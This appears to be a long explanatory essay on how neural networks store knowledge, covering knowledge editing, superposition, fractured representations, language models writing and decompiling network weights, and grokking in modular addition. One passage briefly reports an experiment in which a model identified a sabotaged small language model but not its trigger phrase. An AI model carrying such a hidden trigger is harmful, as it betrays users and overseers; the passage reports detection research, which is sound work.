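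A fact also has consequences. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy, and a visitor to France can't climb it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) used 5,000 edits to test whether changing a fact in a model also changes its consequences. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods tested often failed to make these further changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them. The failures may be partly due to the models, which also have trouble reversing and combining facts they learned in ordinary training. Still, if one stored item caused all the answers that depend on the tower's location, changing that item should have changed them all. More likely, the model stores many of the consequences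 separately.

### How much a weight can hold

If each fact had its own weights, a model could not store more facts than it has weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage capacity by training models on invented biographies whose information content they knew exactly. A model could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of bits, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorising them because they contain no pattern to learn. They found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight.

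Naming one city out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits, so at 2 bits per weight a landmark's location takes up the capacity of about five weights. That is an average over the whole model, and nobody can identify five specific weights that store the location. An edit with ROME may alter millions of weights to change one such fact. Many facts could share the same weights even if each takes up little capacity on average and can be edited without much damage to the others.

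Network A had 68 connection weights and five biases to store 16 true-or-false answers, which contain at most 16 bits of information. If the capacity figures for language models are roughly right for so small a network, it had more capacity than it needed. Its sentences shared weights because their input codes overlapped and training did not reward storing the sentences in separate weights.

### The constraints reconsidered

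Language models easily meet the requirement of semantic description, since their inputs and outputs are words that people use to refer to things. But Davies never spelled out what it takes for an input to stand for something, and the lookup table for the balance scale meets it too. The requirement therefore does little to distinguish tacit knowledge from conformity.

Transformers partly meet even Davies's strict form of syntactic structure. A transformer first gives the token "coffee" the same embedding in every sentence, although some designs add numbers for its position, and context changes the pattern only in later steps. The strict form fails when the wording changes, for example when someone asks about "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars". Budding's weaker form covers such cases, but the inputs must be close in the respects that later steps use, because a hidden unit with a cut-off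 can respond to one input and not to its neighbour. Edits that carry over to new wordings are evidence that inputs are often close in these respects, and they support this constraint better than any measurement of distance.

The evidence for causal systematicity is mixed. A single edit can change the answer to many wordings of the same question while leaving most other facts unchanged, which would not be possible if the network worked like a table with a separate entry for each sentence. This also counts against Ramsey and colleagues, because a difference spread over a whole matrix can amount to a change in one fact. The scattered differences between Networks A and B therefore don't rule out a separate cause for "Fish have eggs". But an edit adds a cause, and Davies's constraint requires that the original answers already had one in common. A better test would remove whatever produces "Paris"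 and check that the network fails on every wording of the question while its answers about the Louvre stay the same. This is hard because the same information may be present in several layers, so if one source is removed, another can supply the answer, as Stich argued about Clouseau.

Even a clean result would apply only to a simple kind of rule. The rule that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris covers many questions with the same answer, while the torque rule covers problems with different answers and relates them by a calculation. A network could have a common cause for its answers about each landmark without having one for its answers to torque problems.

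## Why gradient training leaves regularities implicit

McClelland's network could have followed the torque rule, but it never learned to. Even when a network learns to give the right answers, it rarely has a separate part that someone could identify as the rule. The usual explanation combines four claims. The loss measures only outputs, so training doesn't reward legible internal parts. A vast number of weight settings give the same outputs, and in most of them no single part corresponds to the regularity. A layer of limited width can reduce the loss by packing several features into the same units. Finally, gradient descent adjusts whatever units already exist, so it may encode one regularity several times in different places. Together these claims imply that an illegible network is likely, though not inevitable.

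### What the loss rewards

Two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, however they compute those outputs. On the balance scale task, a network with a working torque unit would have no lower a loss than one that had memorised all 625 answers. Engineers do often add a term to the loss that doesn't depend on the outputs, most commonly weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. But a network with small weights isn't necessarily easy to interpret.

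If the loss is part of the problem, a loss that also rewards orderly activations should produce them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested this by training a second network alongside the main one. The second network was an autoencoder, which passes a list of numbers through a very narrow layer and tries to reconstruct it on the other side. The main network's loss became

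*L* = *L*(task) + λ *L*(reconstruction),

where the last term is the autoencoder's average squared error on the main network's activations, and λ sets how much it counts. If a hidden unit's activity follows a simple pattern across inputs, the autoencoder can reconstruct it easily. Sheppard and colleagues rescaled the activations first, so the main network couldn't lower the error just by shrinking them.

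They trained some networks to draw a butterfly. With the extra term, the hidden units' patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely, although the picture was nearly identical. They also trained a transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 to 96. In a typical run with weight decay alone, the transformer fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on unseen ones. The fastest version with the extra term needed about a twelfth as many steps, not counting the work of training the autoencoder.

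The experiments support the claim about the loss, with two reservations. First, a person may still be unable to interpret what an autoencoder can compress. Second, the transformer trained with weight decay alone also eventually developed regular internal patterns, so an ordinary loss doesn't prevent them.

### Many networks, one function

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, together with their weights, doesn't change any of the network's outputs. A layer of 32 units has 32! orderings, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) adds that if the network uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative totals with zero, each unit can also be scaled by any positive factor. For example, doubling the weights and bias into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the outputs the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter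 Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes a similar freedom in attention steps, where one of the two weight matrices that compare positions can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the other gets a compensating change.

These counts sound more damaging than they are. A reordered network has the same units doing the same jobs, so anyone who could read one version could read them all. The argument needs networks that give the same outputs by different means. Take the function |*x*|, which removes the minus sign from a number, and write *r* for ReLU. Two hidden units are enough to compute it for every *x* from −1 to 1, and they can do so in at least two ways:

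*f*₁(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *r*(−*x*)

*f*₂(*x*) = 2*r*(*x*) − *r*(*x* + 1) + 1

At *x* = −0.5, for example, both networks give 0.5. The first network's units mirror each other, as the two sides of the function do, but nothing in the second network reflects this symmetry. At *x* = −3, the first network gives 3 and the second gives 1. If all the training examples lie between −1 and 1, both networks have the same loss.

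Networks can produce the same output for every possible input and still differ internally. For example, adding two units that always cancel each other out changes a network's hidden activity but not its output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, measured how similar the hidden activity within each network was for each pair of inputs, then compared these patterns of similarity across networks. Some networks that computed the same function had almost uncorrelated patterns, and the scope for such differences grew with the number of spare units.

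Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest weights removes this ambiguity. In that network, how strongly each feature appears in the hidden activity reflects how much it contributes to the function. Weight decay favors small weights, so it may leave less ambiguity than the number of equivalent networks suggests. But the proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer, and training with weight decay isn't guaranteed to reach the smallest possible weights.

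### Three features in two dimensions

A layer of limited width has another reason to be hard to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features **x** into a shorter list **h** and then recover it:

**h** = *W***x**, **x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. The loss is the squared difference between **x** and **x**′, weighted by each feature's importance. If there are more features than numbers in **h**, the directions can't all be at right angles, and features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition.

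Suppose three equally important features, A, B and C, have to share two numbers. The directions can point 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The interference between any two of these directions is their dot product, −0.5. When only A is on, **h** is (1, 0) and the totals for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative totals into zeros, so the network recovers all three features perfectly. When A and B are both on, **h** is (0.5, 0.87) and the network outputs 0.5 for each of them instead of 1, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. When all three are on, the directions cancel, the network outputs 0 for every feature and the error is 3.

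The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and drop C. If each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the others, the best the network can do for C is always to answer *p*. The average errors are:

- **Sharing:** 3*p*²(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p*³ × 3 = 1.5*p*²(1 + *p*)
- **Dropping C:** *p*(1 − *p*)

When each feature is on a tenth of the time, the loss is about 0.017 with sharing and 0.09 with C dropped. When each is on half the time, the losses are 0.56 and 0.25 respectively. They are equal at *p* = 1/3. Sharing gives the lower loss when features are sparse, meaning rarely on, because two are then seldom on at the same time. This advantage also depends on ReLU, without which A alone would produce errors of −0.5 for both B and C.

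Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift when they trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually on, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that common features tend to get cleaner directions because they interfere with other features in more examples, so the same overlap raises the loss more.

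With superposition, a single unit's activity no longer identifies a feature. In the example with three features, the first number in **h** is 1 when A is on, −0.5 when B or C is on, and 0.5 when A and B are on together. An inspector can decode any of these cases using the three directions, but must first work them out if only the activations are available. Elhage and colleagues chose the features and their frequencies themselves, and they considered it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

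### One skull, two networks

Gradient descent arguably makes local corrections to what a network already computes. On any given example, the gradient is zero for every weight into or out of an inactive ReLU unit. A network learning |*x*| therefore adjusts one set of units for positive examples and a partly different set for negative ones. No term in the loss compares the two sides, so the network may learn the same shape twice.

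Kumar, Clune and colleagues looked for this in networks that each draw a single picture (*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, 2025). Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, and recording one hidden unit's activity at every pixel produces a picture of what that unit does. One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations. A visitor saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, and a program mutated the parents' networks, sometimes adding units and connections.

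Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained the same layers from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the finished picture. The two skulls look identical, but the hidden units differ greatly. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some units correspond to the overall shape or to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network's units form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers.

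In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture with no evident meaning and almost always breaks the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it encodes one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should vary independently affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) relates this to causality by pointing out that two representations can match in everything an observer sees and still respond differently to an intervention.

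Limited capacity can't explain the patchwork, since the evolved solution fit in the same layers. Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters more. In the series of images that evolved into the skull, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, and later changes built on it. Gradient descent instead trained the network on the finished image from the start. The researchers suggest that large language models face a similar problem when they learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop a separate version of arithmetic for calculus.

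The findings of Kumar and colleagues hold up against some obvious objections. The patchwork remained when they used only ReLU units, and when they looked for order along combinations of units instead of in single ones. They also published the effects of changing every weight, not only the ones they illustrated. But they acknowledge that the domain is a toy, and that training on many skulls instead of one, or using other architectures, might lead a network to unify what it has learned. Gradient descent also may not be the cause, since in earlier work the same evolutionary method produced larger networks when its fixed goal was to reproduce a Picbreeder image.

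The comparison also favours the evolved network. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated pictures, so they indirectly selected networks whose mutations gave appealing results. The trained network learned from a single picture, which contained no evidence that mouths can open. Its training also covered every pixel, so it never had to use the picture's symmetry to predict an unseen part.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a 2020 model, correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten. GPT-4 got both right, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether it unified its arithmetic or only learned more cases.

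Later work supports parts of the account and qualifies others. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved networks' sparse wiring, redrew the other weights at random and trained them by gradient descent. This time, some hidden units came out symmetric. They also took an ordinary trained network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns, which other pruning methods did not produce at the same size. Gradient descent can find tidier solutions, but in these experiments it did so only with suitable wiring and a suitable depth, which differed from picture to picture. Do and colleagues scored a network by how often a vision model still recognised the picture after a small change to one weight, which measures robustness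 at least as much as organisation.

Lehman and Stanley, who also co-wrote the skull study, tested whether a unified representation helps a network retain what it has learned. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares a hand-built network for |*x*|, in which the positive and negative sides share later weights, with networks trained on the same function. Each network was retrained on positive *x* only, with the slope lowered from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and then raised again. After 20 rounds, the hand-built network had kept the original shape on the negative side much better than the trained networks did. It lost this advantage when the new target was a sawtooth, which breaks the symmetry. It also forgot more when the slope changed in one jump.

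The most direct evidence for patching comes from Lehman and Stanley's experiments with Picbreeder networks. They added spare units, connected so weakly at first that the picture did not change. The more units they added, the more the network forgot during retraining. They attribute this to gradient descent turning spare units into new features that reduce the current error but don't fit the existing organisation. Extra width reduces the pressure towards superposition, but it also gives gradient descent more units to use for patches.

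### The bias towards simple functions

Trained networks often do well on new cases even when they have enough weights to memorise the training set. Many researchers attribute this to a bias in training towards simple functions. Even if training finds the simple function behind the data, the regularity may still be hard to find inside the network.

One proposed source of the bias toward simple functions makes this doubtful. Suppose a unit has two on/off inputs, its two weights and its bias term can each be −1, 0 or 1, and it switches on when its total is above zero. Of the 27 possible settings, 12 never switch the unit on and four always do, so 16 give a constant function. The other 11 each compute a different function, such as "both inputs are on". If large networks are similar, training from random weights tends to end in simple functions because so many settings compute them. But then knowing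 that a network computes a simple function narrows down its weights less. Anyone who knows that the unit computes "both inputs are on" can work out all three of its numbers, whereas "never on" leaves 12 possibilities.

The skull also shows that a network can compute a simple function in a complicated way. The evolved network needed only 24 distinct patterns of activity to draw it, while gradient descent produced a patchwork that drew the same picture. But the transformer that learned division modulo 97 had regular internal patterns when it succeeded on new problems, and other researchers found such patterns in a network that learned modular addition. A bias towards simplicity can therefore produce orderly parts, at least when a short general solution exists and training continues for long enough.

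Sometimes the simple function is wrong. With plain numbers as input, adding weight and distance is simpler than comparing torques, but it fails on some balance-scale problems. In other tasks, even the simplest adequate function may be too long to read, and then no change in training would help. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not easily be compressed below about 100,000 numbers. For the skull, however, a compact solution does exist.

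### Similar features in separate networks

The large number of equivalent networks matters less if training tends to produce similar ones. Networks that start from different random weights end up far apart, but *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes recent evidence that reordering their units to match may bring them close together. Elhage and colleagues point to units that respond to the same property in different networks, such as curve detectors in image classifiers. Which properties a network learns to detect therefore depends heavily on the data and the task, and less on chance than the figure of 10³⁵ suggests.

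The similarity has limits. When Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on a small logic problem, the solutions fell into two families with nearly uncorrelated activity. The survey by Lee and colleagues reports that language models have linear directions for relations whose terms often appear together in text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. Convergence may therefore be most common for frequent features, which also have the cleanest directions under superposition.

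When different networks do learn the same feature, that is evidence that the feature reflects something real in the data rather than an accident of one training run. An interpretation of a unit in one network can also suggest what its counterpart does in another. But researchers can match two units without knowing what either one responds to. Networks can also share features and still encode the same regularity more than once. For example, two image networks could both have curve detectors, yet each could encode the symmetry of a face twice, once for each side.

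## Programs written directly into weights

Someone who knew the torque rule could have worked out suitable weights for McClelland's network and entered them by hand. If those weights were easy to read, storing knowledge in weights wouldn't be enough to make it implicit, and the cause would be how training sets the weights.

Researchers have written rules into networks for decades. KBANN, which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik described in 1994, turns a set of if-then rules into a network's layout and starting weights. For the rule "if A and B, then C", the unit for C might get a weight of 4 from each of A and B, and a bias of −6. Its total input is 2 when A and B are both on, so the logistic function outputs 0.88, and −2 when only one is on, which gives 0.12. Ordinary training can then refine the weights. Tracr, a 2023 tool by David Lindner and colleagues, compiles programs into the weights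 of a transformer so that researchers can test their methods on a network whose workings they already know. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) also mentions a small network that can run Conway's Game of Life exactly, although networks of that size rarely learn to. In this older work, a person or a compiler translated rules that someone had already put into a formal language.

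### A Breakout network in one reply

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that a general-purpose language model could do the translation itself. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of a miniature version of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra had no tools, so it couldn't run code, train anything or test its work. In a single reply it wrote out all 20,486 weights of a network that scored 517 points on average. A network with the same layout scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

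The gap in scores is weak evidence about how writing weights compares with training them in general. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that the same amount of PPO training beat Astra's networks on the other two games, by 89 to 53 and by 55 to 53. Other researchers have also got far better Breakout scores with PPO, though they may have scored the game differently. The internals of the written network are more informative than its scores.

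A team at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, repeated the experiment within days. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, got Breakout scores of 514, 550 and 307 in three runs. They also asked for networks to play a mirrored Breakout and an upside-down one, neither of which exists anywhere else. Those networks averaged 515, while the one for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on either variant, so Astra wasn't recalling a network it had seen. The written weights look nothing like trained ones:

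| Breakout network | Weights that aren't zero | Median size of those | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

Astra's original network uses only 815 of its weights and six of the 32 units in its first hidden layer. Two of those units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The weights into this layer are so large that its units act as switches. On the logistic curve, for example, a total input of 0.08 gives an output of 0.52, but a total input of 200 gives almost exactly 1.

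Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, separately, to turn the network back into Python. The models had the weights and the game's source code and could analyse the weights with software, but they were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Astra took about four minutes and Claude Opus 5.5 about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both models found that the network ignores the bricks. The translation also worked when the models were given no information about the game, and on badly written networks, where the Python reproduced the networks' mistakes.

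This is good evidence that a plan can be stored in weights as separate, recoverable parts. A control would make it stronger, but Goworek and colleagues don't report trying to decompile a trained network in the same way. How explicit the plan is still depends on the reader. A person looking at 815 numbers is in much the same position as someone who reads the balance-scale program and doesn't recognise the logarithms. But the difficulty is in the notation, and a capable reader can overcome it in minutes.

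The models probably worked out a strategy before writing it into weights. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could already write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but the networks whose weights it wrote scored only about 31. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, complained that Takehi and colleagues had left out the obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code. When Goworek and colleagues made that comparison, every model's programs outscored its networks. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs.

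### Twenty unpublished games

Breakout strategies are widely available online, so Lehmann tested nine language models on 20 families of unpublished puzzle-like games. Each model received a game's source code with some levels removed and had to produce a player for the missing levels. When the four strongest models filled in the 57,289 weights of a fixed network, their networks solved 33–56% of the test episodes, even after the models received feedback on their first attempts. Python programs written by the same models solved 97–100%. The networks did well on the easy games (89%) but failed on the hardest one, where the programs did almost as well as on the easy games.

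Much of the difficulty came from the fixed layout. Models that could design their own networks reached 68–90%, but the networks they designed were essentially programs. Exactly 0 was the value of 93% of the weights, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. The models built logic out of arithmetic, using multiplication for "and" and 1 − min(ReLU(*x*), 1) for "not". Ordinary programs under similar limits still did better, at 91% compared with 79%.

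Lehmann also checked whether the parts did what their writers intended. In five strong networks, Lehmann wrote down what disabling named components should do, then disabled them. Fourteen of the 17 predictions held. In one case, disabling the channels that spread a signal through connected squares cut success from 97% to zero. Davies's account of tacit knowledge calls for this kind of causal test, and written networks pass it fairly well.

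Trained weights in the same fixed network solved at most 11% of episodes on the levels left out of training. They could solve 90% when training included those levels, so the network could represent a good solution. Redrawing familiar levels in a new style lowered the success rate of trained networks by 34–79 percentage points and that of written ones by 1–8. The writers could read the rules, while the learners saw only 15–30 starting positions per game, so this isn't a fair comparison of writing and training. It does show that training on the examples alone didn't produce the plan that was available from the source code.

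KBANN combined the two by writing a plan and letting training improve it. When Lehmann tried this with PPO on six of the game families, success fell from 50% to 1%. The written weights were extremely fragile. Random noise one ten-millionth the typical size of a weight cut success from 51% to 31%, mainly by disturbing the exact zeros. PPO's first recorded change was about a thousand times larger than that noise, and a random change of the same size did as much damage as PPO's. Two models could write weights that tolerated far more noise, but PPO then took larger steps and ruined those weights too.

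These results rest mainly on three or four games, and gentler training did less harm. Still, a plan that uses hard switches can be hard to train because the switches have almost no slope for gradient descent to use. KBANN's logistic unit still has a usable slope when its total input is 2, but at 200 the slope is practically zero. When Lehmann trained Astra's own designs from random weights, many had no gradient at all to start from, and they solved about 1% of episodes.

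### Reading networks that nobody wrote

Takehi and colleagues also showed Astra the weights of four small trained networks and asked which game each one played. Astra named all four, but it could have done so without reading a plan out of the weights, because the prompt labelled the inputs by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects", and tied each one to a square on the board. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) needed only three lines of Python to turn the first layer into a heatmap on which Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom. This pattern is a side effect of training, because an input that never comes on gets no gradient and its weights stay near their small starting values.

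Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games to separate layout from rules. Astra recovered the layout every time. For a Whac-A-Mole game, it found all nine holes and identified the game, but its description had the player collecting a mole by stepping on it, rather than whacking it with the "do nothing" action. In a game about a falling asteroid, it did not identify the spaceship below as the source of the hazards. It worked out an unusual rule only in a shooting game, and only in one run of three. Single successes are weak evidence of reliability. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got right answers for three of the original games from a model small enough for a laptop, but over 33 runs per game, Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right less than 40% of the time.

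When the weights don't determine the answer, models default to familiar answers. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained networks on four control tasks and padded them all to the same shape, which matched that of the LunarLander benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. It also answered "English" for all three small text models, although one had been trained on Python code and another on romanised Japanese. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, used a network trained on a well-known photo collection with four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. After Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the split between vehicles and animals, but every pair of classes it tried to name was wrong because it had assumed the usual order.

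The models do recover some structure from trained weights. In all 15 of Kundu's runs on the text models, Claude found the attention component that copies earlier text by multiplying weight matrices together. But finding one component is far from recovering a network's overall design. When sabotage had been present throughout training, Astra identified the sabotaged one of two small language models in all ten runs, but it never found the phrase that triggered the sabotage. Methods that record a network's activations have more information to use than the weights alone.

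### What stopped Qwen's loops

The result that drew the most attention was a repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model from Alibaba that tends to repeat itself when it reasons at length. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and it scored 7.9%. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve the model without gradients. This time Astra had Python and could run the model on up to 50 batches of text. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt also mentioned looping as a possible problem.

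Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one of each pair making progress and the other going round in circles. It averaged the model's activations over each kind and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as the direction of looping, **u**. The weights out of each hidden unit form a list **w**, which pushes the activations along **u** by **u** · **w** whenever the unit is on. The edit replaces this list with

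**w**′ = **w** − 6(**u** · **w**)**u**

Astra edited 64 units in each of two layers, changing 0.016% of the model's weights. A unit that had pushed 0.5 towards looping now pushed 2.5 away from it. Only 33% of answers then hit the limit, and the score rose to 48.1%.

The sixfold gain overstates the repair. Qwen ships with long reasoning switched off, and Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores 44–52% in that default setting. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The edit let Qwen use mathematics it already had. The repair may still be useful, because Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, reached 62.2% by combining Astra's edit with a small edit chosen by gradients.

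The success also doesn't show that Astra had found the source of the fault. Barry got the same improvement from a standard optimisation method that changed an eighth as many weights. Kundu's Claude stopped the loops at the output, partly by making the choice of words more random, and scored 51–58%. A change can override a behaviour without touching its source, as with the edits that changed where a model placed the Eiffel Tower. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) asked models to judge from a language model's weights whether a skill was blocked or missing altogether. Three Claude models did no better than guessing.

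### Handwritten digits

A player can follow a short plan in Breakout by working out where the ball will land and going there, but there may be no such plan for recognising handwriting. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network to classify images of handwritten digits, without giving it any images. Astra designed detectors for strokes and loops and matched them against digits it had drawn itself. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy over three runs, doing well on 0s and 1s and badly on 9s. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and a trained network of the same layout gets 97%.

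Part of that gap comes from the missing images. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a network of 5,994 weights and 50 attempts, with a report after each on which digits the network had confused. Claude was not allowed to use automatic fitting. The three runs ended at 88–91% accuracy. In the best run, hand-designed detectors had reached 83% by the 18th attempt, and accuracy jumped to 89% when Claude rebuilt the classifier from its own measurements of strokes in the training images.

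So the later progress came more from numbers that Claude got from the data than from a cleverer plan. The average pictures also came from the data. They are ten images of 784 pixels each, and nobody could have deduced those 7,840 numbers from a definition of the digits. A better designer might find a compact rule for handwriting, and one task is weak evidence about a whole class. But *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) lists everyday jobs that programmers also struggle to reduce to rules, such as ranking search results by what the user meant. If such jobs depend on thousands of small facts about how people write and what they want, a network for them will need thousands of numbers, whoever sets the weights.

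## Capturing a regularity or only matching its cases

Addition modulo 113 has a short rule, though recognising handwritten digits may not. The rule is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. A network that always gives the right answer may have stored each answer separately. It captures the regularity only if it works out all the answers in the same way.

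A system captures a regularity if it meets three conditions. First, a description of how it gets its answers is much shorter than a list of the answers. Second, the system gives correct answers for cases that were not in its training data. Third, a single internal structure is responsible for its answers to all the cases, as Davies required for tacit knowledge. A system that gives correct answers without such a structure only matches the cases.

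### A table and a line of code

The full table for addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 possible answers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, to specify, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. The expression (a + b) % 113, where % means "remainder after division", has 13 characters, which is 104 bits at eight bits each. This count excludes the definition of the programming language, but the same definition serves every other program in that language.

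A description can also capture part of a regularity. Someone who notices only that a + b equals b + a can drop nearly half the entries and shrink the table to about 44,000 bits.

Most tables can't be shortened this way. If someone filled in the 12,769 entries at random, the chance that any description would be at least ten bits shorter than the table is below one in 500, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. The other entries of a random table also don't help anyone predict a missing one. So when a system answers new cases correctly, that is evidence that it contains something shorter than the list.

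### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 60 comes after 59. At the 2 bits per weight that language models can store, its roughly 227,000 weights could have held the whole table five times over. But it ended up almost perfectly accurate on the 70% of pairs it had not been trained on.

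The network works by turning numbers into angles. At frequency *k*, it represents the number *a* by the cosine and sine of *ak*/113 of a full turn. It uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its attention and feed-forward steps then add the angles for *a* and *b*, using identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer *c* a score, which is roughly the sum over the five frequencies of

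cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

To compute 60 + 70 at frequency 14, the network turns 60 into 840/113 of a turn, which is seven full turns plus 49/113. It turns 70 into eight full turns plus 76/113. The two leftover angles add up to 125/113, which is 12/113 past a full turn. The number 17 also lands at 12/113, so it gets a score of 1.

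One frequency isn't enough to single out 17, because 25 is only 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, 17 and 25 are almost opposite each other, so 25 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves, to find the frequencies in the network's weights. In the embedding, only six of 56 possible frequencies were strong, and the later steps used five of those. For each of 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. Replacing these units' activations with formulas in sines and cosines did not change accuracy. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

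This network meets all three conditions, although it has five copies of the same structure. Its weights take up far more space than the table, but five whole numbers and some trigonometry describe what they do. The regularity is still implicit. Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and someone had to think to look for waves. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that exact analysis is harder for other modular operations, some of which have no comparable formula.

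For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised answers. The rotation circuit formed over the next 8,000 passes, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes to noise from the memorised answers. Weight decay then removed that memorisation, and accuracy rose steeply. Researchers call such a late jump grokking, and the transformer that learned division modulo 97 showed the same pattern. Accuracy alone is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a network has learned a law.

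### Rival algorithms for the same sum

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained in different settings learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition, including the rotation method, which researchers now call the Clock. Transformers use a handful of frequencies, while simple feed-forward networks use all available frequencies, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, use a small set of frequencies.

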